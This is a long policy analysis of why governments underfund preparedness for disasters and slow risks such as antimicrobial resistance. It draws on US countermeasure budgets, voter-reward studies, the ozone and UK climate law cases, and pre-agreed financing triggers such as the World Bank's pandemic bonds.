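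### A need of $66.9 billion

In July 2026 ASPR published a five-year budget for civilian medical countermeasures, which estimated that agencies would need $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level the administration proposed for 2026, they would fall $33.5 billion short, about half of the total.

| Agency or programme | Five-year need ($bn) | Five-year total at proposed 2026 levels ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
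|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| National Institutes of Health | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

The calculation uses the sum Congress approved for 2025 and the sum the administration requested for 2026. For 2027 to 2029, it uses the agencies' professional judgement of what they need. ASPR says the agencies developed these later figures without considering competing priorities. The agencies also left out supplemental appropriations to keep the years comparable.

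The agencies used different methods, which explains part of the difference between their gaps. BARDA estimated what it would need to address every threat that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified and to meet national goals for pandemic influenza. One goal is to deliver the first finished vaccine doses within 12 weeks of the declaration of a pandemic. The National Institutes of Health mostly started from past spending and added inflation. An agency that extrapolates from its current budget will report a smaller gap than one that costs ambitious goals, even if both are equally short of money.

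BARDA accounts for 83% of the total gap. Its estimated need rises nearly eightfold, from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. Even if Congress approved the full amount, BARDA would still have to find enough good projects, negotiate contracts and hire staff to supervise them. A slower increase might achieve more per dollar, but it would leave the country unprotected for longer.

The estimate of need partly depends on what Congress usually appropriates. ASPR reduced its earlier estimates for four stockpile products, one against anthrax, one against smallpox and two against Ebola, because they did not match past appropriations or manufacturing capacity. The stockpile's figure also omits the cost of expanding its inventory to meet every official requirement. The total could therefore understate the cost of complete preparedness and still be more than the government should spend.

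Lawmakers would need to know how many deaths each part of the budget would prevent, and at what cost, to judge how much to spend. The document contains no such estimates. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, Prashant Yadav, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the budget lacks a cohesive plan and that divided responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities. The lack of clear priorities matters most if Congress provides only part of the money, because the agencies would then have to decide what to leave out.

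Congress has so far provided slightly more than the gap calculation assumes. The $1 billion it voted for the stockpile in 2026 was $250 million above the administration's proposal. If Congress kept adding that extra amount each year through 2029, the gap would shrink by $750 million, or about 2%.

The document was also late. The law requires an updated plan by 15 March each year, but the previous one appeared in March 2024. By July 2026 the first of the five years was over and the second had less than three months left. For the remaining three years, the agencies estimated that they would need $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if funding stays level.

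### Hantavirus and Ebola in 2026

Two outbreaks in 2026 tested what the government had paid for in advance. A hantavirus, from a family of viruses that usually spread to people from rodents, caused the ship outbreak that UK officials had to manage. The family is not among ASPR's priority groups for emerging infectious diseases, though the National Institutes of Health includes it in a research network on nine virus families. BARDA says its current funding allows it to support late-stage work on emerging diseases only for pandemic influenza, formally identified threats and technologies that work against many diseases. A promising hantavirus drug could therefore get through early research and then have no federal buyer.

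The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was much larger. By late June it had infected more than 1,000 people and killed 267, according to Hunnicutt (2026), in *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress*. The rare Bundibugyo virus, which scientists identified in 2007, caused the outbreak. The United States has licensed Ebola vaccines and treatments only for a different species, Zaire. The National Institutes of Health had begun work on antibodies against several species, including Bundibugyo, but BARDA planned to start developing Bundibugyo products "as needed" during the response.

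An outbreak in the Congo's Kasai province in 2025 went very differently, ending after 64 cases and 45 deaths. It was caused by the Zaire species, for which the US government already had tests and an antibody treatment in stock. CDC staff carried tests to the country by hand, which helped keep testing going and limit the spread. Better preparation for Zaire probably helped, but two outbreaks are too few to measure how much. The virus in the 2026 outbreak had also probably circulated undetected for months, so that outbreak would have been harder to contain even with a vaccine.

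The White House asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion to respond to the 2026 Ebola outbreak. About $800 million was for humanitarian work, including a quarantine centre in Kenya for exposed Americans, and $500 million was for surveillance, laboratories and other measures to keep the virus from reaching the United States. The request was more than twice the balance of CDC's reserve fund. It was part of an $87.6 billion supplemental request, primarily for the costs of a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House requests $1.4 billion from Congress to fight Ebola outbreak*. Funding for a disease can therefore depend on the politics of a much larger bill, even during an outbreak.

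The same administration had proposed deep cuts to public health agencies and dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had helped lead earlier Ebola responses. The administration's Ebola request included some of the same kinds of work, such as disease surveillance and laboratory capacity. That work was already needed before the outbreak, but the outbreak made a request much easier to justify.

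### Paying for antimicrobial resistance

ASPR lists antimicrobial resistance alongside emerging respiratory diseases as its highest priorities, but it estimates the five-year need for broad-spectrum antimicrobials at $4.46 billion, compared with $15.65 billion for pandemic influenza. Antimicrobial resistance, the slower risk, still has the second-largest need of any individual threat, well above smallpox at $2.26 billion and anthrax at $1.40 billion.

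CDC's *Antibiotic Resistance Threats in the United States* (2019) estimated that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year. Pandemics don't happen every year, but they kill far more people at once, and COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans. If a pandemic that deadly had a 3% chance of starting each year, the figure UK officials once used for influenza, it would cause an average of 36,000 deaths a year. On this rough estimate, the two risks are about equally deadly, yet the need for influenza countermeasures is three and a half times as large as the need for countermeasures against resistant infections.

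This difference does not prove that resistance is underfunded. Pandemics also close businesses and schools, and better influenza vaccines would save lives every winter. Much of the work against resistance, such as keeping hospitals clean and prescribing carefully, falls outside a budget for medical products. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that better care could prevent many more deaths than new drugs. A fair comparison would include all spending on each risk and estimate how many deaths an extra dollar would prevent.

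New antibiotics sell poorly because doctors try to save them for infections that older drugs cannot treat. Achaogen, an American company, went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its new antibiotic. BARDA had helped pay for the drug's development, but this public funding could not make up for the lack of sales afterwards.

The UK has tried to solve this with subscriptions. In 2022 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for access to each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much its hospitals used. A larger scheme followed in 2024, with yearly fees of £5 million to £20 million that depend on a drug's value to the health service. A company can earn a steady income this way without encouraging doctors to prescribe more.

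Subscriptions suit a slow risk because they pay for readiness every year, whether or not there is an outbreak. Once the health service has signed a contract, it can't easily stop paying when attention shifts to other problems. But Britain is a small part of the world market, and its fees alone will not persuade many companies to spend a decade developing a drug. The scheme also pays only for access to useful antibiotics, but not for the testing and infection control that determine how quickly resistance spreads.

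### International funding

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, asked an independent panel how much the world should spend on pandemic preparedness. In *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021), the panel called for at least $75 billion in additional international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. It proposed putting $10 billion of that each year through a new global fund.

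The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened the following year. It pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Governments created it while COVID-19 was still a major concern, but by the end of 2024 donors had contributed or pledged about $3 billion, less than a third of what the panel wanted a new fund to receive every year. Other international programmes also pay for preparedness, so the fund's total understates what the world spends.

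National budgets for global health are less secure than domestic ones. The Global Health Council, an advocacy group, reported that Congress gave the State Department's global health programmes $9.416 billion for fiscal 2026. This was 6% less than in 2025, but $5.619 billion more than the president had requested. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services* reported that funding for CDC's global health programmes stayed at $693 million. Congress rejected most of the proposed cut, as it did for domestic preparedness.

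### Onset speed or a recent event?

CDC received modest increases in most years and tens of billions of dollars during COVID-19, while Ebola spending almost disappeared between outbreaks. A recent, visible event explains both patterns much better than the speed of a pandemic's onset, which cannot explain them because it changes little from one budget to the next.

But fast hazards are more likely to produce such events, so it can be hard to separate the two explanations. One exception is the World Trade Center Health Program, which CDC administers. It treats illnesses linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001, including cancers that can take many years to appear, so it covers slow harm from a highly visible event. Congress funds the programme outside the yearly appropriations process, and its estimated cost rose from $768 million in 2024 to $913 million in 2026, the same amount as CDC's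 entire heading for preparedness and response. Lawmakers can evidently commit money to slow harm when a well-known event caused it, although a sense of duty to rescue workers probably helped too.

Smallpox is harder to explain by a visible event. It has not spread naturally since 1977, yet BARDA and the stockpile still plan to buy vaccines and drugs against it. The attacks of 2001 led Congress to create Project BioShield, which can pay only for countermeasures against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally identified, including smallpox. A visible event can therefore influence spending for decades through the laws and programmes it prompts. The bird flu spending of 2005 and 2006 shows that the event can also be a warning from abroad rather than a disaster at home.

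On this evidence, a recent visible event explains large new sums better than onset speed does, while existing laws and programmes explain much of the spending that continues afterwards. Onset speed matters indirectly, because it affects whether a hazard produces an event that people notice and whether that event meets the legal definition of an emergency. The evidence comes from a small number of mostly American cases, and Congress also considered cost, national security and the number of people at risk. Still, advocates for a slow risk would be unwise to expect steadily worsening statistics to lead to emergency money. A multi-year contract like the UK's antibiotic subscriptions is a more realistic aim, because it needs lawmakers' attention only once every few years.

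## What voters reward and what legislatures take up

Congress votes large sums after outbreaks and much less between them. Many political scientists have blamed voters for this, arguing that politicians favour relief over preparedness because only relief wins elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) provides the best-known evidence, comparing American election results with federal disaster spending, county by county.

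### Disaster spending and the presidential vote

Healy and Malhotra studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 US counties. For each county, they added up federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, using programme codes to separate relief from preparedness. Relief included compensation to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, hurricane and earthquake planning, and training for emergency workers. Their data on property and crop damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural events came from a University of South Carolina database.

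From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Relief spending rose from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a firefighting programme that grew after 11 September 2001, mostly to prepare for terrorism.

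Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did unusually well where disaster spending had been unusually high. They compared each county with itself at other elections, because a flood-prone county in Louisiana differs from a dry one in Nevada in many ways that affect how people vote. They also removed the swings that affected the whole country and controlled for disaster damage and for the county's previous vote for the president's party.

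An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Noisy data cannot explain the whole difference, because the 95% range for preparedness excludes a reward larger than about a sixth of the one for relief.

Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, which is evidence against the explanation that they credit the wrong president for projects that take years. Very large projects earned no reward either. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, so voters may care more about receiving money personally than about whether it comes before or after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly because only 0.4% of preparedness money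 went to individuals.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that vote, but officials may also have sent money to places where support was already growing. The study did not measure news coverage, so it could not distinguish voters who had never heard of a flood project from voters who knew about it and did not care.

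Relief does not always win votes. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled rescue better than the money that followed.

### How a dollar came to be worth fifteen

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles, controlling for earlier damage and relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage.

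They converted this into dollars using national totals. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction saves about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase costs $6.7 million. Each additional dollar of preparedness spending therefore saves $7.37 in a single election cycle.

A levee keeps working after the next election, so the estimate of total savings includes later election cycles. It assumes 4% interest and 6% wear a year, which compound to about 17% and 26% over four years. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 68%, of the one before. With the first cycle also discounted, the savings from all future cycles add up to about 2.1 times the single-cycle figure of $7.37, or roughly $15.

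Later writers often repeat the $15 figure without its margin of error. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105% estimate alone implies a range of about $3 to $27. The conversion to dollars is also approximate, because Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. In a county that received $1 per person, a 1% increase in spending raises the amount inside the logarithm by only about 0.5%. Treating the result as a plain percentage overstates the savings where spending was low.

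The $15 is also an average. Governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra point out, so the next dollar would save less. On the other hand, the figure leaves out deaths and injuries. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) reports that studies of US federal programmes found savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar, and the $7 appears to be Healy and Malhotra's own estimate for a single cycle. Preparedness pays for itself even at $1.15, but that saving justifies a much smaller budget than $15 would.

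### What people want when researchers ask them

Voters may want preparedness without rewarding it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. They report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the combined spending.

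Bechtel and Mannino did not find that people who had lived through a disaster were keener on preparing for the next, whether exposure was measured by people's own accounts or by local records of injuries and economic damage. Patience was a better predictor of support, with the most patient respondents allocating about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient. Governments may therefore be unable to rely on disasters to build public support for preparedness.

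Information had a larger effect. A randomly chosen group read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the $44.43 million given by a group that read only a general introduction. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. The increase is small for such a dramatic claim, and it may not last, since people chose the amounts in the same survey in which they read the claim.

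Cost had a modest effect too. Respondents considered a local dam that would prevent about $20 million in flood damage. Cutting its price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support from 63 to 68 out of 100.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and information about past losses could increase support for preparedness, even without a forecast of future losses. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief.

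The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on this research, suggests that legislators who act on this support would improve their chances of re-election. The evidence doesn't establish that, because the survey measured opinions rather than votes. Respondents also wanted their states to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief, so legislators can infer little about which one respondents would choose.

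*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey that asked 2,932 Americans to choose between disaster prevention and relief. In that survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention first, and 20% wanted relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, found similar priorities, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points.

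Gilens and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had either raised or declined to raise spending on prevention or relief. Any increase was paid for with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending won 3.3 times as much extra support as raising relief spending. It also increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

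To check whether people vote this way in practice, they found eleven general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure devoted to disaster prevention. Voters passed nine (82%), compared with about 75% of legislature-referred measures overall. With only eleven cases, the difference amounts to less than one referendum. Legislators may also hold these votes when they expect to win, for instance after a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will approve costly prevention when it is on the ballot.

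Experts called the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, 64% of voters approved Proposition 1E, which authorised $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support was higher in Los Angeles County, at 67%, although most of the money would go elsewhere.

### Why support may not become votes

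Everyone in the governor experiment knew what the governor had done, but in a real election a policy wins votes only from people who favour it, know who was responsible and care enough to change their vote.

Healy and Malhotra's election data and the later surveys could both be right, because a popular policy can win few votes if few voters know which party paid for it. For example, if 70% of voters favour a flood programme, 5% of those know which party paid for it, and 10% of that informed group would switch to that party because of it, the party would gain 0.35% of the vote. If only 50% favour a relief payment but 60% of those know which party paid for it, the same switching rate would gain the party 3%, more than eight times as much.

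Some evidence suggests that voters reward preparedness more when it is visible. In the late 1990s, under a Democratic president, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% higher in participating counties than in others. This evidence is only suggestive, because FEMA selected the communities and they may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where observers credited the programme with limiting the damage.

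Publicity can influence officials too. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullin and Hansen in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that would require a substantial tax increase.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says politicians are unlikely to face a backlash for spending on disaster prevention if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent. These conditions are hard to meet, especially for climate policy, which Gilens and colleagues describe as one of the most polarized issues of the time.

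Most of this research also concerns floods, storms and epidemics. Gilens and colleagues define a disaster as a discrete event, so their results are weak evidence about whether voters would reward work on a slow harm such as antimicrobial resistance. Lack of awareness is probably a bigger problem for slow harms, because voters never see a project work during a disaster.

### Officials' reasons for setting catastrophic risks aside

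Officials also have their own reasons for neglecting prevention. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 about risks that could ruin or end humanity. All worked on artificial intelligence or biotechnology policy in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, companies or civil society groups.

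Several sources described a system that acts only after disasters. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that people would not see why they should have taken pandemics seriously until one had happened. The adviser also said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because their everyday work concerns whole populations, while governments treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions.

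Lack of time was another reason. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can think only about the next thing. Others pointed to competition between countries. In a pandemic, for example, a government that makes a vaccine will face intense pressure to supply its own citizens first, whatever it has agreed beforehand.

Interviewees also described more mundane obstacles. A health security expert said that when a health ministry asks for preparedness money, treasury officials want to know exactly what they would be buying and what return it would bring, but budget officials have no standard definition of preparedness. One interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in a few years it would be possible to use the phrase with a general without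 sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

Advocates can occasionally benefit when an issue gets little attention. One interviewee persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research, even though the member of Congress did not particularly care about the subject. Advocates can win such changes without a public campaign, but a provision that few people noticed may have few defenders when someone proposes cutting it.

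Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 interviewees represent policymakers in general. They found them through trusted contacts, direct approaches and further recommendations, and people who consider the subject a waste of time were probably less likely to take part. Still, most of the obstacles the interviewees described, such as ministers' lack of time and the treasury's need to know what its spending would achieve, could exist even if every voter favoured prevention.

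### How a problem gets a legislature's attention

Four theories help explain which problems overcome these obstacles. Anthony Downs proposed the earliest in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In his "issue-attention cycle", experts know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event or discovery alarms people, who demand a quick solution. Their enthusiasm fades as they realize what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. The public then turns to other issues, often before the problem is solved. But the agencies and programmes that the government created while interest was high usually survive and do some good.

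John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews about US health and transport policy. He found that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when a problem suddenly looks urgent or the political situation changes, perhaps after an election. Advocates then have a short time to attach a prepared solution to a problem. Disasters can open these windows, as can a worsening statistic or the scheduled renewal of a law.

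In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined focusing events, the sudden, harmful events that draw political attention to a problem. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence depended partly on whether an organized group was ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 clearly influenced Congress, which had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade and passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the accident.

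Rob DeLeo, who also worked on the survey of legislators, studied laws passed before a disaster in *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), which compares American debates about pandemic influenza, nanotechnology and global warming. He argues that projections and worsening indicators can make a future problem seem urgent. H5N1 bird flu made a pandemic seem urgent in this way. It prompted the emergency spending of 2005 and 2006 and led to a lasting law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which created BARDA.

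| Theory | What it predicts for sudden risks | What it predicts for slow risks |
|---|---|---|
| Downs: attention cycle | A surge of interest after a disaster, then decline once the cost is clear | Interest fades long before the harm does, so progress depends on what the surge leaves behind |
| Kingdon: policy windows | A disaster opens a window, and prepared solutions have the best chance | A statistic, an election or a renewal date can open a window without a disaster |
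| Birkland: focusing events | Action is likely if organized advocates are ready | Action is less likely, because there is often no event to use |
| DeLeo: anticipatory policymaking | Legislatures can act early if warning signs worsen quickly | Legislatures can act, but gradual indicators make urgency harder to establish |

Even sudden disasters do not reliably lead to prevention. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties with more damage received more relief but no significant increase in preparedness. Ordinary floods apparently create few opportunities to change policy, while a disaster on the scale of Katrina sometimes creates one.

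Even that effect can weaken quickly, as it did in New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the defences were still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, and some repairs had taken place by then, but the wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

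### Ozone depletion

Ozone depletion is a slow risk that led to strong laws, an important exception to the pattern of such laws following sudden disasters. Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Some CFCs remain in the air for about a century, so much of the damage would come long after people had used them.

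The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or pumps, and many consumers had already stopped buying the cans. Interest then declined, much as Downs would have predicted, although industry was using more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate but were not required to make any cuts in CFCs.

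Two months later, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

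Whether the Antarctic "hole" counts as a focusing event is debatable. Its discovery was shocking and the public learned of it quickly, but the hole had developed over many years and nobody could attribute a particular death to it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on global models rather than on the Antarctic findings, because scientists had not yet established the hole's cause. Even so, the discovery very likely influenced the governments behind the negotiators. Arguably, the hole was an indicator that worsened fast enough to have some of the political effect of a disaster, as DeLeo's theory would predict.

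It also helped that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs, and that a few companies made most of the chemicals. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A believable date was therefore enough for governments to act before the substitutes were on sale, and DuPont could expect to profit from the change.

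Scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to recover in about 2066, nearly eighty years after the Montreal Protocol. Few politicians who approved the protocol could have expected voters to reward them for a recovery that would take so long.

### The UK Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 was even less connected to a single disaster. It required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, through five-year limits. The campaign for the law began in May 2005, when Friends of the Earth launched "The Big Ask". Supporters lobbied their representatives, and 412 of the 646 members of the House of Commons signed a motion calling for a climate bill.

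Party politics created the opportunity for a climate bill. David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives in December 2005 and used environmental policy to change the party's image. He joined the call for a bill in September 2006, and the Labour government announced one two months later. Neil Carter and Michael Jacobs, in *Explaining radical policy change* (2014), attribute much of the change in climate policy at that time to competition between the parties. Jacobs had advised the Labour prime minister Gordon Brown, so he knew the process well but was not a detached observer.

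The government also had an economic argument that a finance ministry could use. The Treasury had commissioned a review from the economist Nicholas Stern, who estimated in October 2006 that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, compared with about 1% for limiting it. Economists disputed the discount rate behind these figures, but the government could now answer the question of what return the money would bring, which Nathan and Hyams's health expert had found awkward.

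The severe floods in England in the summer of 2007 cannot explain the decision to legislate, because the government had already published its draft bill. The Commons approved the bill by 463 to 3 in its final vote in October 2008, during a financial crisis. Under Downs's theory, support should have weakened as economic worries grew, but the parties had already committed themselves.

The Act was also easier to support than a tax. Britain's emissions were already well below their 1990 level, partly because power companies had replaced coal with gas. Wind power was another substitute, though aviation and farming had few good alternatives. The Act set limits without saying which households and industries would bear most of the cost. Lawmakers could agree on the goal in 2008 and leave later governments to settle many of the arguments about how to reach it.

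### What took the place of a disaster

In both cases advocates had an indicator that people could follow, some substitutes that were available or promised, and an organization that kept working when public interest was low. The table compares these conditions with those for antimicrobial resistance, which has many national plans but far fewer binding limits.

| | Ozone depletion | UK climate law | Antimicrobial resistance |
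|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Ozone levels over Antarctica, along with CFC production | National emissions each year | Estimated deaths and patchy laboratory results |
| Substitute | New propellants, then new refrigerants | Gas and wind power in place of coal | Few new drugs, though vaccines and hygiene reduce the need for them |
| Organized advocates | Scientists and environmental groups | Environmental groups, with support in every main party | Doctors and health agencies, but few patient groups |
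| Who would pay | Mainly a few industries, some of which could sell the substitutes | Largely left for later governments to decide | Health services, farmers and patients |

These conditions are not enough by themselves. American climate advocates had the same science, similar technologies and strong organizations. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have put a price on emissions, which made its costs more visible than those of the British Act, and the two American parties were increasingly divided on the issue. Two successes and one failure are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that how a law distributes its costs can decide the outcome.

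Antimicrobial resistance is at a disadvantage on every row of the table. A hospital cannot replace antibiotics in surgery as easily as a factory can change the gas in a spray can. Patients who die of resistant infections often already had another illness, and their families may never learn that resistance played a part, so few families campaign about it.

The indicator may be the easiest of these to improve. In September 2024, UN members agreed on a non-binding goal of cutting deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030. Most countries still lack a fully equipped national reference laboratory. Building those laboratories would help doctors choose the right drugs now and give campaigners a national figure that a government could promise to reduce.

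## Committing money and action before the crisis

Most emergency money arrives after a debate about whether there is an emergency. Governments and aid agencies can hold that debate earlier and agree on a measurement that will trigger payment. In October 2022, flood forecasts for Nepal's Karnali river basin reached a level that the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had chosen in advance, and WFP gave about 12,500 households $117 each.

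A commitment like this needs an indicator (here, the river forecast), a threshold at which to act, money set aside, a named person who must release it, and a plan for false alarms. Some AI companies' safety policies also have indicators and thresholds, based on tests of what a model can do.

Together, the indicator and the threshold form a trigger. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that a trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. If the trigger depends only on measurements, such as an earthquake's magnitude, the fund can pay within days or weeks. Ordinary insurance can take months or years, because someone has to assess the damage first. But the measurement may not match the harm, so the fund can pay when little has happened or fail to pay in a disaster.

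The named person matters because warnings easily get lost inside organizations. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) drew on interviews with 30 people at donors, aid agencies and early-warning bodies. Country staff watched the warnings, but headquarters usually made the decisions. Staff might forward a warning by email and feel they had done their part. At one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared a response would put them over budget. They didn't know the agency had funding arrangements to prevent this.

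Few funds plan for false alarms. Madhav and colleagues suggest restricting payouts to agreed uses, or moving unspent money into a pool for emergencies that the trigger misses. They know of no epidemic fund that does anything similar.

### Acting late or acting for nothing

An official who receives a warning can act immediately and risk wasting money, or wait and risk paying much more later. If early action costs *E* and a late response costs *L*, acting early is cheaper on average when the chance of a crisis is greater than *E*/*L*.

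The drought figures below come from a study for the UK's aid department, which Bailey cites. The Ebola figures are WHO estimates of the monthly cost of an effective response in West Africa in 2014, at the start of the outbreak and four months later. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, quoted them in 2020.

| Crisis | Acting early ($m) | Acting late ($m) | Expected cost of waiting if the chance of a crisis is 25% ($m) | Break-even chance |
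|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought in Wajir, Kenya | 85 | 257 | 64 | 33% |
| Drought in southern Ethiopia | 209 | 1,614 | 404 | 13% |
| Ebola in West Africa | 5 | 490 | 123 | 1% |

If the chance of drought is 25%, waiting is cheaper in Wajir, but acting early is cheaper in the other two cases. Bailey calculates that donors could mistakenly fund early action three times in Wajir, or eight times in southern Ethiopia, before spending as much as one emergency response costs. These figures are slightly too high because donors who act on every warning also pay for early action when a drought does occur. Including that cost, they can afford two false alarms per drought in Wajir and six in southern Ethiopia.

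The break-even chances in the table hold only if early action eliminates all of the later cost. If it eliminated only half, the chances would double. Including the value of the lives that early action saves, which the table omits, would lower them.

Officials also face personal consequences that differ from the public ones. If a donor spends money on a famine that never comes, its staff can easily identify who approved the spending, while many governments share the blame for a late response. One aid worker told Bailey that asking donor officials for early money meant asking them "to put their jobs on the line". A threshold agreed beforehand gives those officials some protection, because they can show that they followed the rule.

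### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the slow international response to Ebola in 2014. The facility had a pool of donors' cash, which a steering body could release at its discretion. From July 2017 it also had up to $425 million of insurance, $320 million of it in bonds and the rest in similar contracts with insurers.

Investors who bought the World Bank's pandemic bonds lent it money for three years. If an outbreak met the conditions in a 386-page prospectus, they lost some or all of their money, and the Bank passed on what they lost to fight the disease in the poorest countries. In return for this risk, they earned interest of 6.9 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the safer class of bonds and 11.5 points above it on the riskier class, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic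 Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payout in a coronavirus outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the Bank's borrowing countries. At least two countries had to have recorded 20 or more deaths each, and laboratories had to have confirmed over 20% of cases. Cases also had to be growing exponentially, and at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began.

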